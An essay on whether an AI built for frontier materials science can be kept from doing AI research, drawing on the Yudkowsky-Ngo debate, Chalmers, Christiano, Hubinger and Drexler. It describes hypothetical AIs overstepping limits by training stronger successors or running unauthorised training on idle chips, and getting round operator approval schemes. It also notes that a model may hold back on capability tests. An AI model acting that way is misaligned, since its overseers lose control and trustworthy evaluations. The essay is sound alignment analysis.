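# Whether an AI able to do frontier science can be kept from improving AI

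## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

In some plans for making advanced AI safe, a developer would build the first very powerful AI for one scientific or engineering job, give it little ability beyond that job, and use the result to protect the world from the less careful AI projects that follow. The usual example of such a job is designing advanced materials or molecular-scale machines.

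A team might want an AI that can design a new class of materials that no chemist or physicist yet knows how to make, but that can't build a better AI. The question is whether one system can meet both requirements. The second matters because the case for a limited system depends on its limits staying where the team found them. An AI that can improve itself or build a stronger system may not stay at the level the team tested.

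### The plan behind the question

Much of the vocabulary comes from two sources in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their builders intend. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The other is Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote much of the material on AI.

A *pivotal act* is an action, done with the first powerful AI, that prevents later AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act* has a wider definition that includes any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but the narrower sense is the one that matters for limited AI. The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer would not qualify, nor would making a billion dollars on the stock market, because the next AI project would go ahead just as before.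 Arbital compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Raising the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would make an important difference, whereas slowing the deal by one percent would not. One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is using an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them more than a year to work on alignment every hour.

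Building something safe is easy if it doesn't have to do any of this. Arbital gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding an act that is big enough to matter and that an AI could perform without the abilities that make it dangerous.

The *minimality principle* is a rule for choosing among such acts. Yudkowsky (2017) proposed it in *Minimality principle* for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad ability across many fields. The rule is that the first AGI should do the least dangerous thinking that suffices for the task. He argued that every bit of extra power adds danger at that stage, so the AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the AGIs close behind it from destroying the world six months later.

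Yudkowsky ranks plans by how dangerous the thinking needed to carry them out is, so a plan with few physically risky steps can still score badly. For example, a plan for the AI to persuade every government to halt AI development involves no hazardous equipment, but it requires an AI that is very good at predicting and influencing people. A plan to design molecular machinery sounds far more alarming, yet the AI might carry it out by thinking mostly about atoms. Yudkowsky applies the same rule within the AI's own thinking, where it should use dangerous but sometimes necessary kinds of thought as rarely as possible.

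MIRI (2017) made this part of its strategy. It expected that a project with a sufficient lead could end the period of acute risk by using AI to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. It called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI", where "minimal" describes the system's abilities. The builders would still work as hard as they could on safety, and they would keep the abilities to a minimum because MIRI expected each added ability to make alignment harder.

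The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supports a large change of course for humanity but objects to the strategy of achieving it through a single act by a single actor, on the grounds that an institution willing to do this causes harm just by being willing. MIRI itself changed strategy in 2023 and made policy its first objective. The technical question still matters to people who reject the strategy. A company that sells an AI for chemistry, with no thought of a pivotal act, could also want the AI to be useless for building stronger AI.

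Materials and nanotechnology are of interest partly because of what they might make possible. Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes a limited AI that designs or deploys nanotechnology, provided this gives its operators a direct route to something decisive, such as preventing hostile superintelligences. The bigger attraction is that these fields deal with matter rather than minds. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that is extremely good at understanding material objects and technology but models minds, possibly including its own, only in approved and simplified ways. Several dangers seem to depend on detailed models of minds, including the manipulation of programmers and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version does so again. If that is right, an AI that thinks only about matter might be powerful and still lack some of the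 most worrying abilities.

How much nanotechnology could do is a separate argument. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, the engineer Eric Drexler cites the physical analysis in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* and a 2006 review of it by the US National Research Council, whose recommendations he describes as favorable. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* is more critical. It starts from a phrase that Yudkowsky appears to have coined for one such machine and examines what it would take to build one.

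The minimality principle is also hard to apply in practice. It tells a team to build no more ability than the task requires, but nobody knows how much that is, so the team would have to guess. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human abilities and work at human speed, or at a hundred times that speed. The research group could name only one public study that works through a question of this type, and it concerns energy production.

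### How a language model is trained

Yudkowsky wrote the principle before large language models became the leading kind of AI. Whether anyone can keep such a model from becoming skilled in a particular field depends on how it acquires the skill.

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

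In *pretraining*, the weights start out random. A program shows the network a passage from an enormous collection of text and checks what probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns chemistry and programming without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict text about chemistry and computer code, and it does not store them in neatly separated, labeled places.

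*Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model, usually on material chosen for a purpose. The developer may supply examples of good answers. Or the model may attempt tasks while people, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, score the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This second method is called reinforcement learning, and it can teach a model to be polite or to carry out long tasks.

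All of this takes *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so doubling both takes about four times as much compute.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, even as it solves new problems, unless somebody trains it again. But people seldom use the bare model. They usually run it in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and that may let it run programs, read the results and continue for hours. Without any change to its weights, a model can accomplish much more in a good scaffold than in a poor one.

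### What counts as improving AI

The materials AI could improve AI in four ways, some of which a team could notice or prevent much more easily than others.

The AI could change its own weights. For example, it could write thousands of practice problems about crystal structures, train a copy of itself on them, and replace itself with the copy. This requires access to the file that holds its weights and enough compute for the training.

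An AI could improve itself without changing its weights, by changing its scaffold and tools. For example, it could rewrite its own instructions, keep better notes, or write a faster simulator. This may require only permission to edit some files. It is also awkward to forbid, because a materials scientist might write a faster simulator as part of ordinary work. *Self-improvement* covers both these changes and changes to the weights.

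A third route is to design or train a *successor*, a new AI system with, for example, a different network structure or a better training method. For language models, this is hard to distinguish from self-improvement. A retrained copy that replaces the original could be called either, depending on whether one considers it the same AI, but the danger is the same in both cases.

Finally, the AI could improve what goes into AI development, such as chips and data. Permitted work can itself produce the forbidden result. A new semiconductor, or a material that carries heat away from a processor more quickly, is a success in materials science, and it may also give every AI developer more compute. This could happen even if the AI had no information about that use and was not aiming for it. The effect would probably be slow, since people would have to manufacture the material and build chips with it,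 but a team that wanted to rule it out completely would have to give up part of the science it built the AI for.

*AI research*, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, includes all four. *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), the text of a talk by Drexler, describes AI development as a collection of relatively narrow technical tasks that AI can take over piece by piece. If so, the ability to improve AI comes in degrees. A model that fixes a bug in training code has contributed a little, and almost any system that can program could do the same. It therefore looks hopeless to require that a system that writes its own simulations give no help at all to AI development. A more useful question is whether an AI could do frontier science, meaning research that produces results human experts have not yet reached, while being too weak at AI research to advance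 that field.

### Not able, not trying, not allowed

"Kept from improving AI" can mean that the AI is not able to do it. Such a system would fail to produce a better training method, however the request was worded and however much it was encouraged, because it lacks the knowledge or the skill. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this kind of limit in an AI that is no more powerful than its tasks require. According to the article, such an AI is possible in principle if researchers can solve the safety problems involved, but an AI built for limited tasks would not automatically refrain from improving itself. One variant is an AI that runs on known algorithms and does not modify itself, or does so only very weakly.

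It can also mean that the AI does not try. Imagine that the materials AI has idle chips and knows how to train a stronger version of itself, but carries on with the crystal it was working on. ("Try" describes where its actions lead and implies nothing about feelings or wishes.) This is hard to arrange. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that greater ability is useful for nearly any goal, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. That includes designing materials, so a designer would have to remove the pull towards more ability in each of the many places it could arise.

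An AI can also be forbidden to improve AI, with something outside it enforcing the rule. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI searches freely for strategies within one field but needs its operators' permission before searching across all fields, and the operators check the results before it continues. Anthropic's block on frontier AI development in its model Claude Fable 5 is such a rule in a commercial product. A law or a lock on the computing cluster would be other examples.

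People easily confuse these three protections and treat evidence about one as evidence about another. A model's refusal to help with AI research is very weak evidence about whether it could help, and a poor result on a test of AI research may mean that it lacks the skill or that it held back. The protections also fail in different circumstances. A rule works only while it is enforced. An AI that does not try is safe only if it behaves the same way in situations nobody tested. Lack of ability would depend on neither enforcement nor consistent behavior, which makes it the most attractive of the three, but it lasts only until somebody trains the ability in.

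It also matters who starts the work. An AI might act on its own initiative, as when the materials AI finds its simulations too slow and, without being asked, spends a night using the laboratory's chips to train a stronger version of itself. Or a person might use the AI for AI research, as when an engineer at another company rents it and asks it to redesign a training method. An AI with no tendency to improve itself might still help the engineer as well as it could. Not trying therefore protects against only the first case, while lack of ability protects against both. A rule covers whichever cases are chosen by whoever writes it. For example, a laboratory could forbid its AI to start training runs unasked but let its own staff use the AI for AI research. Arbital notes that an AI built to follow orders remains a temptation to its users for as long as they have it.

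Some cases fall between the two. For example, a manager might tell the materials AI to speed up the project by any means it can find, and the AI might decide to train a better model. This counts as the AI's own initiative, because the manager asked only for materials and the AI chose to do AI research.

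## Arguments that science and AI research draw on one ability

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early argument that a sufficiently able machine would improve machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

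Good's argument is hard to fault, mostly because its conclusion follows from his definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. But a materials AI that follows the minimality principle doesn't have to meet that definition. It could be better at chemistry than any chemist and still be very bad at designing a training method, in which case Good's argument wouldn't apply. Good gave no reason to think such an AI is possible or impossible.

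Six years earlier, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had required less, only a machine "good enough" for people to put it to work designing an even better one. Such a machine needs only the skill of designing better machines, which it could have while being useless at chemistry, and which a machine brilliant at chemistry could lack. Neither version gives any reason to expect the two abilities to occur together, and ruling out the materials AI would require showing that they do.

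### Taking "intelligence" apart

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that it no longer depends on intelligence being a single thing. He begins with an ability G that is *self-amplifying*, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming. Suppose people can build a system whose G is δ times their own, where δ is more than 1. That system can build another whose G is at least δ times its own, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, G grows at least a hundredfold in 49 generations.

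A second ability, H, is any ability people care about, such as doing science. H grows along with G as long as a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. Chalmers adds that the systems must use their abilities, and he thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely reason they wouldn't.

Chalmers's argument requires that ability at programming bring ability at science. The worry about the materials AI requires the reverse, that enough ability at science brings ability at AI research. The first could be true without the second, because a superb programmer might write a program that does chemistry, but a superb chemist can't necessarily write programs. Chalmers calls it an open question how far different abilities go together, and he warns that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in artificial systems.

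Chalmers's analysis also shows why some skill at AI research need not lead to a runaway process. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% improvement makes possible a further 5%, which makes possible a further 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%. A materials AI with such returns could make a somewhat better copy of itself but then improve little further. Chalmers doubts that returns would fall off like this. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

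Chalmers briefly considers limiting an AI's abilities, for example by building a system that answers questions or carries out particular tasks but has no autonomy or goals of its own. He isn't sure this is feasible, since the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. He also expects such limits to be unstable in the long run, because somebody will eventually build AIs with the full human range of abilities. He allows that limited systems could be a useful first step.

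The limit he describes is mainly on goals, so it has more to do with whether an AI would try to improve AI than with whether it could. A team planning a pivotal act could also accept his point about the long run, because the team needs the system to stay limited only until one job is done.

### Yudkowsky's argument from search

In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the skills to develop together, in a long written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that MIRI organized. They spent much of the debate on whether an AI that could do important science could also manipulate people or take over the world. Yudkowsky's side is easier to argue for AI research, because training a neural network is much closer to ordinary engineering than manipulating people is.

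Yudkowsky described solving a hard problem as a search in which the solver considers possible inputs, works out what each would lead to, and scores the results. A chemist choosing how to make a crystal might score each method by how well the resulting crystal conducts electricity. An AI researcher choosing a training method scores each option by how well the trained model performs. Nothing in the description is specific to chemistry or AI. Yudkowsky held that a system's danger comes from the strength of its search, however the system carries it out.

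He also argued that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use one set of patterns that fit together and apply to every one. He expected most kinds of training to produce something like this before producing a separate solution for each subproblem.

He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. Training that makes it very good at driving red cars also makes it good at driving blue ones, even if it has never seen one, because the two tasks have so much in common. He said that the first red-car driver that training finds will probably be able to drive blue cars too, not that a system able to drive only red cars is impossible. The analogy explains the claim well but doesn't support it, because a car's color obviously has nothing to do with driving it, while whether the subject of research matters to doing research is the point in dispute.

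For evidence, Yudkowsky pointed mainly to humans. People design cars, although the brain has no region for that as it does for vision. Natural selection favored ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the resulting genes were enough for people to build nuclear power plants. He also cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields, but GPT-3 was more general, and simpler in structure, than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would be.

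Ngo replied that humans may be a special case. The genome can't hold much knowledge about the world, so each person has to learn almost everything from scratch, which favors brains that learn quickly and generally. A neural network keeps what it learns in training, so it doesn't face the same pressure. Ngo added that evolution hardly optimized human brains for science at all, which suggests that an AI could reach Einstein's level at science without reaching a similar level at things evolution did optimize for, such as gaining power over others.

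Yudkowsky accepted the point about the genome and broadly agreed with the point about science. But he thought that people who don't know what the skills have in common will always overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortices would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear. Ignorance about how science works inside a mind therefore doesn't favor either side. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not found a way to explain what he thought the skills have in common.

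*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, so a genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. Yudkowsky took a less absolute view and thought that an AI might prove a theorem just beyond human reach by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns and searching with them, without understanding mathematics deeply. Science is harder because the AI must form hypotheses about the real world and, on many views of science, also plan experiments. Only analyzing data that other people have collected would fall somewhere between theorem proving and science in difficulty. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that a pattern-memorizer needs a sharp change in how it thinks before it can reason reliably about open scientific problems, as humans supposedly did. Ngo doubted that humans had gone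 through such a change.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these pieces, the case against the materials AI looks roughly like this:

1. The task requires new ideas across many fields.
2. Producing those ideas requires general problem-solving and fast learning.
3. Anything that has both can learn to do AI research.
4. So an AI that can do the task can do AI research, or could soon learn to.

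The first premise depends on the task. In a later session of the debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what kinds of thinking inventing nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky listed throwing away generalizations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He expected the result to include equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has now.

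Ngo wondered whether nanotechnology might be more like cars. A car has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and perhaps the deep principles of engines weren't very important for building the early ones. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo didn't dispute this, but the history supports him more than he seems to have realized. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Better knowledge of heat later helped engineers improve them.

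Engineering sometimes gets far ahead of theory, and some discoveries come from searching a very long list of candidates with existing methods. AI systems that predict protein structures and new crystals are examples of such searching. If a team could find a pivotal act of this kind, the first premise would be false for its project and the argument would fail. Yudkowsky said he knew of no such act. The first premise seems likely to be true for a whole technology that doesn't exist yet.

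A good argument about practice supports the second premise. Neural networks usually become skilled by making an enormous number of attempts. Nobody can give an AI a billion attempts at building a molecular factory, because real tests are expensive and Yudkowsky thought that accurate simulation would take an impossible amount of computation. The AI would have to succeed with little practice in the field, and anything that does so is, more or less by definition, a fast learner.

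Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways of getting narrow systems to do more of the work. If there were too few simulations, for example, they could train another narrow system to help produce them. Yudkowsky answered that this second system would need the same missing examples. He is right if the examples exist nowhere, but less obviously right where physicists already know the equations and solving them just takes too long. In that case, a team can run some exact calculations and train a faster approximate model on the results.

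Many shallow thoughts might also replace deep ones. Yudkowsky imagined a system that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts per minute where a person would think one deep thought per hour. He couldn't rule it out, but he thought it would be a very strange surprise, and he suspected that a system trained until it could do science would have learned something deep. GPT-3 was the main language model under discussion at the time, and language models have since become far better at science. This progress doesn't settle whether shallow thought is enough, because the models have also become better at AI research, and one can't tell from a good scientific result whether it came from deep thought or a great deal of shallow thought.

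People could also supply the missing generality. Ngo argued that humans will fill in whatever AI can't do. The second premise is about what it takes to produce the ideas, and chemists working with an AI could meet that requirement even if the AI couldn't on its own. The chemists might choose the questions and invent the concepts while the AI did the searching. This is probably the easiest way around the premise, but the more of the thinking the chemists do, the closer the task is to something they could have done without the AI. Yudkowsky thought that a pivotal act would take an AI noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering; otherwise he would have been gathering the smartest people he could find to do it directly.

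Ngo's remaining objection was that specialized instincts can contribute a lot to performance. He said that people with much less general ability than John von Neumann, one of the most able mathematicians of the twentieth century, would have outdone him in soccer, art and music. Perhaps science also depends partly on specialized instincts. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine something with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee becoming a superhuman scientist through specialization, and he seems right about that extreme case. But the materials AI only has to be bad at AI research, not at everything outside materials science.

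The third premise seems the safest. AI research has a large published literature, most of the work happens on computers, and many experiments produce a score within hours or days. If an AI can learn a field that no human has mastered, it can probably learn AI research too.

There is still a gap between the second premise and the third, because "general" may mean different things in them. Nanotechnology needs an AI that is general across physics, chemistry and mechanical engineering, but not obviously one that is general across everything. The behaviorist genie from Arbital, which thinks well about matter and poorly about minds, would have this kind of partial generality.

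Much of AI research doesn't require reasoning about minds. Somebody who trains a neural network writes programs, does linear algebra and statistics, and reads graphs, mostly without needing to consider what anyone thinks or wants. A system that could reason only about matter and mathematics might find training code as familiar as a fluid simulation. To keep it from doing AI research, its builders would have to exclude some kinds of engineering while allowing others.

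The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that an AI must be a fast, general learner to do the task. The third premise nearly follows from it, apart from that gap, and little of the argument remains without it. In the debate, the support for the second premise consisted of evidence from one species and one early language model, and an argument about practice. Ngo said that thinking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position more compelling to him, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic. In another session, they discussed Ngo's similar complaint about Yudkowsky's older writing on self-improvement. Ngo thought it relied too heavily on one very powerful abstraction, and that such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world.

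### Having a skill and being able to acquire it

The argument's conclusion is that the AI can do AI research "or could soon learn to", and these are very different claims. Suppose the materials AI fails every question on a test about training methods. If it was trying, this shows that it lacks the skill today, but not whether it could learn the skill in a week with the textbooks and a small computing cluster.

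Psychologists have had trouble finding *far transfer* in humans, in which training in one field improves performance in a distant one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, reviews studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. The benefits for other mental skills were small on average, and close to zero in the better studies, where the comparison group also did some engaging activity. An older experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon suggests why. After a few seconds' look, chess masters remembered positions from real games better than weaker players did, but they lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of their expertise consists of familiar chess patterns, which don't help much with other tasks.

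If expertise in materials is mostly knowledge of many patterns in materials, an AI could have a great deal of it and be no better at AI research. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants an AI that can do science but not improve AI.

But able people do change fields. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he became a lead author of the 2020 paper on how language models improve with more weights, data and compute. His career is consistent with the studies of far transfer, because people can learn a new field even if their expertise in the old one doesn't carry over. Those studies measure whether practice at one thing makes people better at another without further practice, not how long a good physicist takes to learn machine learning.

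Whether the materials AI is more like the stock of patterns or the physicist again depends on the second premise. A discovery at the frontier is by definition missing from the training data, so the AI has to work out something new during the job, even if its weights stay fixed. What it learns that way could be useful for crystals and little else. Chalmers's warning also applies to the human evidence, since a neural network might transfer skills much better or much worse than a person.

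When Ngo suggested that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little awareness of itself, Yudkowsky likewise separated the question of whether science requires an AI to model itself from the question of whether the AI would be so close to doing so that it could easily start by accident. Similarly, an AI that has driven only red cars may still drive a blue one the first time something points it at one.

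An AI system can acquire a new skill with almost no modification. Ngo proposed a planner that only solves hypothetical problems, and Yudkowsky answered that the same planner, unchanged, would plan for the real world as soon as somebody entered the real world as the hypothetical. Similarly, a laboratory program that uses earlier results to choose the next furnace temperature to try may be able to choose the next setting for a training run if someone describes the run to it.

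An AI can also learn to handle longer tasks than those it was trained on. Ngo suggested limiting an AI by training it only on experiments that last a few hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but the same increase would turn three days into a month, so a team that relied on this limit would have to measure how long the AI could actually keep track of a task.

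In other cases, acquiring the skill may take much more. The AI might need weeks of reading and experiments, somebody might have to fine-tune it on thousands of worked examples, or it might need most of its pretraining again. The AI would do poorly on a test of its current abilities in all of these cases, so the test wouldn't show which one applies. A team needs to know whether acquiring the skill would take longer than the project, or would use so much compute that the operators couldn't miss it. An inability that lasts for a six-month project is enough for that project, even if a determined effort would remove it.

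Yudkowsky did not plan to rely on an AI being unable to do a task. He thought a team might be able to align a system to refuse to drive blue cars even though it could. He also called it possible, though not the default, to build an AI that designs nanosystems without being superhuman at manipulating people. He ranked writing AI code as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. If anyone found a workable way to align such an AI, he expected about 98% of the method to be getting the AI not to think about dangerous subjects that the job doesn't need.

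## Designs meant to do science without self-improvement

Researchers have proposed several designs for an AI that does science without becoming more powerful. Most predate today's language models, and their inventors were usually concerned with other dangers, such as an AI that manipulates people or develops its own goals. A design can work well against those dangers without stopping the AI from doing AI research.

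### Known algorithms on a large cluster

The simplest idea is to build an AI that doesn't modify itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes one that runs on algorithms people understand and gets its power from the size of the computer. In its example, builders run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computing cluster and get a system that can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. People would continuously watch what the AI was doing and which problems it was trying to solve.

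Building an AI that doesn't improve itself would make several alignment problems much easier. If an AI rewrites itself, its builders need to know that whatever made it safe will survive the rewriting. If it stays as they built it, they have only one system to understand. But they give up whatever the AI could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how much that is, so it's unclear whether such a project could reach a powerful AI before its competitors. Arbital gives this as one reason why MIRI didn't restrict its research to these designs.

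Today's language models fit part of Yudkowsky's description, because people wrote the algorithm that trains them and their weights normally stay fixed after training. But he also wanted an AI whose internal representations were clear enough for people to monitor its thoughts, and nobody can yet read a language model's weights that well.

The design withholds only self-modification, so such an AI could know the whole literature on training neural networks. Arbital also warns that a team can't get this kind of AI just by intending to build it. People can't rewire their own brains, but they invented calculators because they don't always think the way they would like to. An AI that would do better by thinking differently might likewise build an aid for itself. Its operators would have to supervise it constantly to catch this, and they might still miss some cases.

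The materials AI would have plenty of opportunities to train other AIs. Suppose it needs the energies of a million candidate crystals, and each exact calculation takes an hour. It could run a few thousand of the calculations, train a small neural network on the results, and use the network to estimate the rest. Materials scientists do this routinely. The AI would then have designed and trained another AI without changing its own weights. If it next trained a network to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, it would have something much closer to a successor, still without having modified itself.

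### Christiano's objection

In the comments under the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing AI. AI researchers already rely on powerful software, which he expected to improve, probably smoothly, until human involvement no longer helped. If a team can control a known-algorithm AI, he didn't see why letting AI help design the next system should change the problem.

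Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky was worried that AI might be extremely good at making AI more capable and much worse at helping to make it safe. He agreed that this would be a serious difficulty, but thought it would come from the uneven mix of skills, whether or not the AI was modifying itself. A project could refuse the AI's help and develop more slowly, but he thought this was doomed unless the whole world became convinced that the situation was dire.

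AIs might also start designing new AIs of their own accord. Christiano answered that a team whose AI does things the team doesn't want has already lost, so this would do it little further harm. He saw a possible exception if progress were extremely fast, because a small failure inside the project might then grow into a rival that could overpower the project.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the kind of scenario he worried about. He thought that aligning an AI is harder than making it powerful, and he expected AI that creates AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. Yudkowsky also said the known-algorithm design would matter only if a large organization, perhaps with somewhat better algorithms than anyone else, could give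 up the gains from AI that improves AI without falling behind a smaller organization that accepted them.

He didn't count ordinary training as self-improvement, because people still understand the algorithm afterwards. Another commenter asked about an AI that keeps improving the set of features it uses to describe its data. Such an AI could become far more capable without its algorithm ever changing.

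Christiano wasn't convinced. He accepted that AI research may be easier to check than alignment research, because an experiment can show whether a model improved, while judging whether it is under control may require a person. He thought that would be a reason for people to concentrate on alignment, but it wouldn't make AI useless for alignment work. And if alignment is the harder problem, he argued, AI assistance speeds everything up without changing the odds very much.

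Christiano seems right that the distinction between self-modification and other AI research is of little use. A project that forbids its AI to change its own weights but lets it train other networks leaves open most of the ways an AI can improve AI. His claim that the team has already lost is weaker. A materials AI that starts one unauthorized training run has disobeyed, but if it is no more capable than before, the operators have a good chance of noticing and stopping it. They have a worse chance once the run has produced a more capable system. A ban on self-modification therefore gives the operators some time to catch a mistake, depending on how quickly AI research produces more capable systems.

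### Searching one subject at a time

Another proposal, from Yudkowsky, lets the AI search freely within one field but requires its operators' approval to search across all of them. He wanted the wider searches to be rare and visible to the programmers, but he doesn't work through an example.

Suppose a team asks for a ceramic that is as hard as existing ones but doesn't shatter. The AI searches freely through materials science, trying different compositions and firing temperatures. It finds that thin soft layers between hard plates would stop cracks from spreading, but that no furnace process can stack the plates finely enough. Mollusks stack plates that finely when they make mother-of-pearl, which is about 95% brittle mineral, with thin layers of protein and other organic matter between the plates. It is far tougher than the mineral alone. So the AI asks permission to look in biology for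 a protein that sticks to its ceramic.

The scheme would work about as well as it could if the operators allowed only a narrow search. They could let the AI search for proteins that bind to one mineral, and exclude everything about disease and toxins. A chemist would make the proposed protein and test it before the AI continued.

Next, the AI needs to know how the layers will behave under stress. An exact calculation for that many atoms would take far too long, so the AI asks to look for a faster method in machine learning. The project may stall if the operators refuse, but if they agree, the AI will think about network structures and training methods, and some of what it finds may also work for language models. They could compromise by giving it a training program that people wrote and letting it choose only the training examples. The resulting simulator would probably be less accurate than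 the best one possible, but it might be good enough for ceramics.

The AI might also never ask, since a search for a faster simulator could easily count as materials science. The team would have to decide in advance where materials science ends and AI research begins, even though both use programming and statistics.

It is also unclear how to build such a boundary into a language model. A program that searches an explicit list of methods could label each method by field and skip those from forbidden fields. A language model has no such list, and a single step in its reasoning may draw on several fields. The scheme also assumes that cross-field searches are rare. If frontier science constantly needs ideas from other fields, the operators might face hundreds of requests a day and start approving them without much thought.

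These measures limit what the AI is allowed to do but don't remove any skill it has at AI research, so one careless approval is enough for it to use that skill.

### STEM AI

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal he called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also check that it wasn't processing information about anything else, using transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a neural network is computing.

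The design mainly aims to keep the AI from learning about people. Like the behaviorist genie, the AI would be worse at tricking its operators, and Hubinger suggested that an AI that never models agents might also be less likely to become one. He thought such a system could still be enormously valuable, and might even give its builders a decisive strategic advantage by solving protein folding or developing nanotechnology. They could use that advantage to invest heavily in aligning other AIs, which would be very close to a pivotal act.

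Any ordinary definition of STEM includes machine learning, and Hubinger didn't exclude it from the training set. He worried that a model that considered only things inside its sandbox could create other models that considered things outside it. This suggests he thought the system might be able to do AI research.

Hubinger also pointed out that STEM AI would be no use for alignment work, because aligning an AI with people involves thinking about people, and the design is supposed to be safe because it avoids doing that. Its inventions might therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making anyone better at aligning it. For a team that wants to prevent AI from improving AI, this is close to the worst combination of skills. STEM AI would have by design the imbalance that Yudkowsky feared would arise by accident. Hubinger suggested concentrating on applications that might help with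 alignment, such as simulating whole human brains, but he was unsure how far this was possible or how much it would help.

Developers could try to leave machine learning out of the problem set. Experiments would have to test whether they can remove a field cleanly, but some of machine learning would be very hard to remove even in principle. Training a neural network requires calculus, linear algebra, statistics and programming, and a materials AI needs all of these for its own work. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, is an efficient use of the chain rule, which students learn in a first calculus course, so an AI capable of frontier science could probably rediscover it.

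An AI that had never seen the machine-learning literature might still work out in outline how to train a network. It would have more trouble rediscovering which settings work for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because people learned those from expensive experiments. So it might be far behind the leading companies, and would stay behind until somebody gave it the literature or a very large cluster.

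### Drexler's specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) based a proposal on this difference between what an AI can work out and what somebody has to tell it. He assumed an unusually difficult situation in which AI can already improve AI rapidly, nobody can see how the systems work inside, and commercial pressure means that people will use them anyway. He proposed using AI's ability to improve AI to make safer AI.

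The operators give the AI an existing system and a measure of improvement, and it produces a better system by that measure. Drexler would ask for the smallest system that can still learn everything a set of tests requires, rather than the smartest one. This is the "minimum description length" that MDL stands for. Facts about the world take up a lot of space, and a good learner can pick them up later, so a very small system has to leave nearly all of them out. It also can't deduce them by intelligence alone. For example, no system can work out the vocabulary of Chinese without some information about Chinese. Drexler thought the same was true of much of chemistry, because chemistry depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron.

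The developers would then copy the learner and teach each copy one specialty from material they had checked. They could compress each specialist again, this time keeping only what its job requires, which could remove its ability to learn. They could also start every task from the same saved copy of the specialist, so that nothing it picked up on one task carried over to the next.

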